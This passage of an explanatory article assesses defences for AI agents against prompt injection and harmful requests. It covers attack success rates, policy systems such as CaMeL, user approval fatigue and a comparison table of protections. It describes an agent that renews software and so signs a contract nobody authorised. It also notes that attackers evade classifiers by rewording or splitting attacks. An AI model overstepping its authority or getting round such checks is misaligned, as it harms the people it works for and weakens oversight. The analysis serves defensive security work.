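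Attacks worked best on the open-ended tasks. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of them, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. Progent and two similar systems kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. But on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and one of the others gave the agent only tools that read information, so it could carry out neither an attacker's instructions nor the to-do list.

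Even routine work raises cases that a policy's author did not foresee. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. It needs the software to process invoices, so it tries to renew. The supplier and amount are both within its limits, so a rule that checks only those would allow the payment, even though renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

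Debenedetti and colleagues accept that CaMeL requires users to write and maintain policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he struggles with such policies.

When the rules do not settle a case, most of these designs ask the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, since they use an assistant to avoid tedious work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect tired or overloaded people to approve unsafe actions. They add that even an attentive user can miss private data that an attack has hidden in a draft with invisible characters, and that an email is harder to review by voice than on a screen. Experts can also make mistakes, as the security researcher Troy Hunt did when he fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jetlagged.

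These expectations are reasonable, but they do not show how often people approve attacks. That rate probably depends on how often the software requires approval. People will pay more attention to each request if the system requires approval only for unknown recipients than if it requires approval for every email.

### When the output is the harm

Limits on actions help much less when a user asks the model to write malware. If the model's only action is to return text to the user, a permission check can't distinguish this request from one for a legitimate security tool. Running the code in an isolated environment protects the provider's machines, but the user can copy the code and run it elsewhere.

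Bhattarai and Vu accept that their proposal has the same limit, since it does not stop a user with permission to send email from sending something harmful.

Rules enforced outside the model can still help to a limited extent. A provider can verify its customers and offer help with exploits only to security professionals. That limits who can ask, but a professional can misuse the code or have an account stolen. If the agent carries out an attack itself, for example by scanning a company's network, software can restrict the agent to addresses that the customer has proved it owns. This protects other companies from the agent, but not from someone who takes code the agent wrote and runs it on their own computer.

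People use these models too much for human reviewers to check everything, so a model trained to judge whether the content itself is acceptable, a classifier, or both have to do it.

The table compares these protections with input validation.

| Protection | What it guarantees | Against whom | How it fails | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Every accepted input fits a defined format | Anyone who supplies input | The format allows harmful content, as free text does | Rejects unusual but legitimate input, and is too strict for most emails and chats |
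| Alignment training | Nothing for every input, but makes many attacks rarer | Users who want harmful help, and outsiders who plant instructions | Attackers find wording that works and reuse it on other copies | Refusals of harmless requests, and sometimes worse performance on ordinary tasks |
| Classifiers | Nothing for every input, but block many attacks that the model would miss | The same people, as long as a provider or developer runs the classifier | Attackers reword the attack or split it into harmless-looking parts | False alarms; two injection filters cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half |
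| External limits | No action outside the plan or policy, if the software is correct and checks every action | Mainly outsiders who plant instructions; little use against a user who wants harmful text | False summaries, steered choices, poor policies, careless approvals and software flaws | With CaMeL, about 13 points fewer tasks completed on the strongest models tested and 22 on average, before adding policies; a poor fit for open-ended tasks |
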